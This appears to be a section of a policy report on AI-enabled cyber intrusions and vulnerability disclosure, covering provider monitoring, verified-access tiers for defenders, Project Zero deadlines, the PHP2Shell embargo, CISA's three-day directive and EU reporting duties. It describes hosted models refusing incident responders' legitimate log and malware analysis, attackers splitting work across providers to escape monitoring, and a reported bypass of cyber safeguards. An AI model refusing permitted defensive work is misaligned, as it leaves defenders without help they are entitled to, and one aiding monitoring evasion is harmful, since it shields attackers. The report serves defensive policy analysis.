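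OpenAI's 2026 threat reports add little on this point because they mostly concern other kinds of misuse. The contents of the February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), list scams and influence operations but no intrusions. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the October report on the Russian and Iranian accounts are both about propaganda.

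Google's May report describes a closer example, PROMPTSPY, which is malicious software for Android phones that uses Google's Gemini model to decide what to tap on the screen. Its operators can replace its servers and Gemini credentials while it is running, and Google Threat Intelligence Group takes this as a sign that the operators expected defenders to block some of them. People prepared this fallback in advance, so it is not an example of an agent finding a way around a block by reading about vulnerabilities.

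Published reports are a poor guide to how often agents look up vulnerability information after being blocked. Providers choose their most notable cases and summarise months of activity in a few pages, so they could leave out a routine search for an advisory. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to analyse. Counting how many of these accounts were used to look up vulnerability information soon after a failure, and recording what happened next, would be more informative than selected cases.

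### What providers can't see

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its maker can't monitor it. The operator of exploit_agent ran some models this way. Closing accounts therefore works best while hosted models are far ahead of open ones, and they are now only a few months ahead.

Attackers also divide their work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that more of them were using several models. One likely Russian operation had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title also describes this pattern. One provider may then see a request to explain an error message while another sees a request to tidy up a script, and neither request looks like an attack.

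Some attackers use stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a company's programs use a paid service. Anthropic describes an activist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on such keys, which made the activity appear to come from their owners. It is better to cancel a stolen key and tell the owner, who may not know about the theft, than to close the owner's account, because that would punish a victim.

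The hardest problem is telling legitimate security testing from an attack. A tester hired by a bank may send a model the same requests as a criminal attacking it. The difference is whether the bank agreed, which a provider usually can't check from the conversation. If the provider trusts every customer who claims permission, it will help some criminals, but if it trusts none of them, it will block many defenders.

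### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face had this problem during its investigation in July. To reconstruct what the intruder had done, its staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face wrote that the hosted models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team therefore switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

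Anthropic's safeguards hindered the people investigating the attack, while the OpenAI agents that carried it out had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised companies to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run on their own computers.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defenders can't depend on tools that may refuse to examine malicious code or flag their account in the middle of an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business is built around open models, but other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports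 high refusal rates for many defenders.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models will perform. The argument is strong when applied to log analysis, where refusing stops almost no attackers and delays defenders by hours. It is weaker for writing difficult exploits, where the best hosted models can still do things that open ones can't, so a refusal may deny an attacker help they couldn't get from an open model.

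Providers have also been under pressure to restrict their models. Forlini reports that in June the administration invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. A company whose product has just been blocked for being too permissive will probably refuse more than it needs to. The alternative that Hugging Face relied on may not always be available either, since Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports that the administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

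### Verified access

OpenAI checks who the customer is and then relaxes the safeguards. In August 2026, it divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate system that screens requests about security, and OpenAI recommends it for work such as incident response and malware analysis. The model can still refuse some requests because it was trained to. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to refuse less, which at that time meant GPT-5.6-Cyber.

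OpenAI tested the difference with requests for advanced work such as building exploits and getting past login checks.

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to how often the model complied with these requests, but most defenders rarely need to build exploits. The test doesn't measure how often Blue would refuse to read an intruder's logs, which is the task Hugging Face needed help with. It also counts only how often a model complied, so a criminal who got hold of a Red account would benefit just as much from the 95% compliance rate.

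For that reason, the checks on customers matter as much as the model. OpenAI requires proof of identity and a legal statement about how the customer will use the model, limits the permitted uses, and monitors the accounts. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes accounts much harder to steal. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

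Companies also need to get verified access before an attack, because one that applies during a break-in may get approval after the intruder has gone. Large companies can apply early or run their own model, as Hugging Face did, but a small firm may have neither the staff nor the hardware. It might do better to rely on a security supplier that already has access. OpenAI offers its models to such suppliers for use in their products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). It has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

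A sensible arrangement would probably combine these. Companies could let their hosted models help almost anyone analyse a past attack, and check identities only for work that creates new attack tools. Some requests would still be hard to classify, because explaining how an intruder's exploit works can also teach someone to use it.

### Sharing between companies

When an attacker uses several services, the companies that run them can see the whole campaign only by sharing information. They mostly exchange indicators, such as email addresses, web domains and network addresses that an attacker has used. In one case, OpenAI (2025) closed a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least one of the ChatGPT accounts used an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

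Indicators go out of date so quickly that descriptions of behaviour are often more useful to share. If GTG-20006 changed every address it used, another provider could still recognise its pattern of rebuilding a program each time a security product detects it. However, detailed descriptions can also show attackers what to avoid, so companies have good reason to share some of them privately. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the sharing works.

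### Privacy

To monitor in this way, a company must examine what its customers write, or have software do it. Customers give models private source code, clients' secrets and sometimes details of their medical problems. Monitoring for adaptive campaigns is particularly intrusive, because a company can link a failed attack this week with one last month only if it has kept a record of both.

An investigation can uncover personal details about a model's users. Anthropic's report on GTG-10007 says that two of the operators were undergraduates in Hunan, and that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned all this. An investigator following a false alarm could learn the same things about an innocent student.

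An intruder's logs often contain working passwords, so sending them to any outside company creates a new risk for a victim already dealing with an attack. For Hugging Face, one benefit of using its own model was that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left its systems. With verified access, the provider still receives the data and monitors the account.

But the attacks also seriously violate privacy. GTG-20006 stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one government agency, and the activist using stolen keys took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The people in these records never agreed to any provider's terms, and monitoring may be their only protection if the organisation holding their data has weak defences.

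This justifies some monitoring, but not keeping every conversation or letting staff read whatever they like. Software can check conversations first, so that staff read only the ones it flags. Providers can delete unflagged conversations sooner than flagged ones, and they can usually share an attacker's addresses and methods without handing over whole conversations. They also need a quick way to restore accounts they close by mistake, particularly for defenders in the middle of an incident.

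## Whether to publish less about vulnerabilities

Apart from any limits model providers set on an agent's behavior, the people who find and fix vulnerabilities can reduce the information available to it by publishing less or publishing later. Security researchers debated whether to do this for decades before AI agents existed. Agents make the question more urgent because they can use a new publication within hours, while most companies still need weeks to install a patch.

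### What withholding can achieve

The main argument for publishing less is that attackers can use the information quickly. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked on the PHP2Shell fixes, warns that anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies that knew about the flaws tried to keep them quiet until release day for the same reason.

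Agents also weaken one of the main arguments for openness. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, argues in its disclosure policy that its proofs of concept rarely help attackers, because turning one into a practical attack takes a lot more work. Anyone skilled enough to do that work could usually find a flaw without help. This was a good argument when the work needed a specialist, but the ExploitGym results show that agents can now do much of it. Project Zero also argues that one flaw is often only part of an attack, and agents weaken this argument less. The Firefox exploits, for example, would still have needed a way out of the browser's protections.

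Withholding an advisory achieves little once the patch is public. Anthropic's best model built its Firefox exploits without seeing the advisories. Project Zero considers a public source code patch "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even if the developers don't label it as a security fix.

Publishing less would probably hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can spend days studying one promising patch, but a security team responsible for hundreds of programs can't do that for every patch it installs. The team needs somebody else's analysis to decide what to fix first, write detections and catch incomplete fixes, such as the first one for PHP2Shell.

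Details also help people recognise false claims. Dusch examined several supposed PHP2Shell exploits from social media and found that they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. An administrator who knows how the flaw works is much more likely to notice this.

The argument for delay is stronger for a working exploit than for an explanation of the flaw. Experts needed about four days to exploit PHP2Shell, even with the patch and full advisories. A reliable public exploit on release day would have let anyone attack without that delay. It would also have given defenders a better way to test their systems, but most of them needed the extra time more than the test.

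### Who gains time

| Option | What happens | Who gains time | Who loses time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The finder publishes everything at once, perhaps before a patch exists | Defenders who can protect themselves without a patch | Everyone waiting for the patch |
| Delayed details | The patch comes first and the technical report some weeks later | Slow installers, if attackers can't work from the patch | People who write detections or check fixes |
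| Early notice | The public learns that a flaw exists, but not what it is | Companies and administrators who need to prepare | Maintainers, if the notice helps an attacker find the flaw |
| Advance access | Selected companies get the patch in secret | Those companies and their customers | Everyone else, if the secret leaks |
| Automatic updates | The fix reaches users as the advisory appears | Users whose software updates itself | Users who have to test or install updates themselves |

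### Deadlines and delayed details

Project Zero gives a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw. If the supplier meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. If the supplier misses it, the team publishes the details, though it may allow 14 more days when a fix is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

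The threat of publication is meant to make suppliers fix flaws faster. Project Zero's researchers had previously let suppliers choose the publication date, and for over a decade many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the deadline, only 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a patch by July 2025. Project Zero also reports that one supplier's response became 40% faster over seven years. Other things changed in those years too, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement, but PHP2Shell had no deadline, and its fix kept stalling until outsiders reported a working attack.

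Himanshu Anand, a security specialist whose proposals The Decoder summarises, thinks the 90-day deadline is now too long. He wants suppliers to start work as soon as a report arrives and researchers to push for shorter deadlines, because flaws no longer stay secret. In one case he cites, other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours of the start of an embargo. No Linux distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

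That case supports Anand's argument that vulnerabilities can't reliably be kept secret for long, but it also shows the harm of publishing before a patch exists. Tom's Hardware describes two Linux flaws from 2026 that became public long before 90 days had passed, one of them, Dirty Frag, in just over a week. People generally assumed that attackers already had exploits. If so, secrecy would mostly have kept defenders uninformed.

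Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, gives a rough idea of what a shorter deadline would do. It covers 46 flaws reported in 2026 whose 90-day deadline had passed by November 3. Suppliers fixed 37 of them within 90 days, but only 15 within 30. With a 30-day deadline, about two thirds would have become public before a fix existed, unless the suppliers had worked faster. Some would have, since people often work to the deadline they are given, but it's unlikely that all of them could have.

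Project Zero hasn't shortened its standard deadline. The flaws it reported in late October 2026 still have 90 days.

### Early notice without details

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publicly announcing each vulnerability report within about a week of sending it to the supplier. The notice lists the supplier, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline. Willis (2025) explained that the trial was meant to help companies that build other firms' software into their products. A phone maker, for example, may take months to include a fix that its chip supplier already has. If the phone maker knows a fix is coming, it can ask for it and plan an update.

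The results so far are inconclusive. The median time to a fix was 75 days for flaws reported between June and December 2025, which are listed in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, and 42 days for the 57 flaws reported and fixed in 2026. However, the 2026 figure leaves out 50 flaws that were still unfixed in November. If we count only flaws whose 90 days have run out, and treat the unfixed ones as slow, the medians are about 76 days for 2025 and 70 for 2026. Even that small difference may have nothing to do with the notices, because the mix of products also changed.

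The trial has produced even less data on the delay it was designed to shorten. For 46 of the 57 fixed flaws, the list gives "Unknown" as the date the first user's device was protected. For the other 11, the fix reached a device the same day, but all 11 were in products such as Windows and VirtualBox, whose makers can send updates directly to users. The 2025 list has one useful example, a Samsung flaw whose fix took 21 days to reach a phone.

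Six flaws were past their deadline on November 3. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of those dated from March 17.

Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about it. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a Hacker News forum discussion, the commenter woodruffw was worried about small, stable projects, which may make only a handful of security-related changes in 90 days. Someone who knows a fix is coming can watch for it and will probably recognise it at once, so the race to install it starts before the advisory appears.

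PHP2Shell provides some evidence that a hint can be enough to find a flaw before a fix is available. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard says that on October 16, one of the original researchers told his company that something was coming in PHP. According to Barnes, Chainguard found the flaw that night using its own tools and a leading AI model, with a simple prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Lorenc was defending his decision to break the embargo, so he had a reason to stress how easy the flaw was to find. But OpenAI had found it independently in August. If Lorenc's account is right, a notice that names only a product can help an attacker with a good model decide where to look.

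Not every vulnerability notice is dangerous. Project Zero lists many flaws in the same few products, such as Apple's image software, and a capable attacker would search those products anyway. A notice about an obscure project helps attackers more, because few people would otherwise have looked there.

Announcing the date of a release is a milder kind of early notice. Windows Forum's *PHP Critical Security Release Set for October 21* (2026) told administrators when to expect the PHP update while details of the flaws were still partly unverified. This gave them time to find their servers and arrange for staff to be available. Krazit reports that many sites went offline in anticipation, and Greig counts hundreds that companies and governments took down on release day. Switching off a server keeps agents from attacking it but also makes it unavailable to users. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei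 (2026) was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted.

### Advance access for defenders

The PHP project had good reasons to share its patch early. Dusch explained that a fix has to pass through distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, then through the official container images and other images based on them. The team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, whose filters could protect websites that hadn't patched yet. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team didn't know.

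Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins, since the expected wave of mass attacks didn't come at first. He also calls the outcome lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. It is therefore difficult to tell how much the embargo helped. Whittaker takes Amazon's record of an attempt on October 17 as a sign that some skilled attackers had a head start. That may be too strong, because Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would work on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

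An embargo gets weaker as more companies join it. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, says that close to 100 vendors were working to this one. Suppose each has only a 1% chance of leaking. The chance that at least one leaks is then:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why even trustworthy companies can't keep a secret reliably in such a large group.

The companies also disagree about when an embargo should end. Lorenc argues that disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks. Adermann says vendors had seen only failed attempts. Chainguard's early release gave anyone who took its packages about six hours of extra protection, while everyone else had to wait. Barnes agrees with Adermann because somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. This is a convincing objection to ending an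 embargo over failed attempts, but keeping one after a confirmed attack would be unreasonable.

Space Rogue, a security veteran who works for Semgrep, defends embargoes just as strongly. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a later case in November, when a company published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Semgrep had used its advance notice to prepare detections for its customers. Space Rogue blames the early publication on a desire for attention.

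Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with affected third parties. It has seen embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included. The last problem is especially hard to solve because a small hosting company's customers need the fix as much as a large one's.

More of these disputes are likely. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the case to the flaw Dan Kaminsky found in DNS (the internet's system for looking up addresses), which also required many suppliers to coordinate. She expects AI-assisted researchers to cause many more such disclosures because they are all examining the same basic software.

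### Automatic updates

Installing updates automatically when the advisory appears avoids much of the dispute, because defenders get full details and attackers who read them find fewer unpatched machines. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) cites an article that calls for investment in automated repair and large-scale patch coordination before attackers exploit the current delay.

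This is easiest for products that the supplier controls, as the same-day fixes on Project Zero's list suggest. But the supplier has to keep the code change private until the update is ready. Even Mozilla, which can update Firefox automatically, often leaves fixes in public code for weeks before releasing them. An open-source project that develops everything in public would have to make an exception for security fixes.

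Most servers can't fully use this approach yet. Many companies need to test updates first, and PHP passes through a long chain of distributors, so no single organisation can update every copy. Automatic installation also makes a takeover of the update system more damaging, because the attacker could then send malicious software to every user at once.

### CISA's three-day deadline

A government can require organisations to respond to vulnerabilities faster instead of limiting what people publish about them. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer the rest. For the most serious ones, agencies have three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect the affected system. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) attributes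 the change partly to hackers' use of AI.

According to ExecutiveGov, the deadline for patching a flaw depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether CISA lists the flaw as exploited, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳曉莉, 2026) reports that deadlines for known-exploited flaws were previously mostly 14 to 21 days. The new deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade. Agencies facing a three-day deadline must also check whether someone has already broken in, which matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

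The rules extend beyond the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by December 7. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, strongly encouraged other organisations to adopt similar policies.

CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Private-sector patching times of weeks or months support his doubts. However, the directive allows agencies to disconnect a system they can't patch, so meeting the deadline doesn't always depend on how fast they can test an update.

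In the PHP2Shell case, CISA gave federal agencies until October 29, eight days after the patch, to address the exploited flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Even a short CISA deadline can therefore leave attackers more than a week to attack unpatched systems.

CISA's catalogue also shows that some information helps defenders much more than attackers. Security teams can see from a listing that a flaw is urgent, but the listing doesn't include instructions for exploiting it. But somebody has to study the flaw to answer CISA's questions about automation and control, and outside researchers need technical details to do that.

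### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to share some vulnerability information early, but mostly in private. Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell hardware or software in the EU have had to report an actively exploited vulnerability in their products within 24 hours of learning about it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. These reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

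The reports give the authorities more time to warn other organisations, but writing them takes up the manufacturer's time during an emergency. The reports could also leak. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that governments would be collecting details of unpatched flaws, which spies or criminals could steal or misuse. The final Act lets a response team delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries for good security reasons. The reporting duties are less than three months old, so it's too early to know whether the benefit of the warnings will outweigh the risk of leaks and misuse.

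The duty also starts too late to help with many zero-days. The Act requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, so an attempt like the one Amazon recorded on October 17 probably wouldn't count. CISA counts failed attempts too, so the same event could put a flaw in the American catalogue without requiring a report in Europe.
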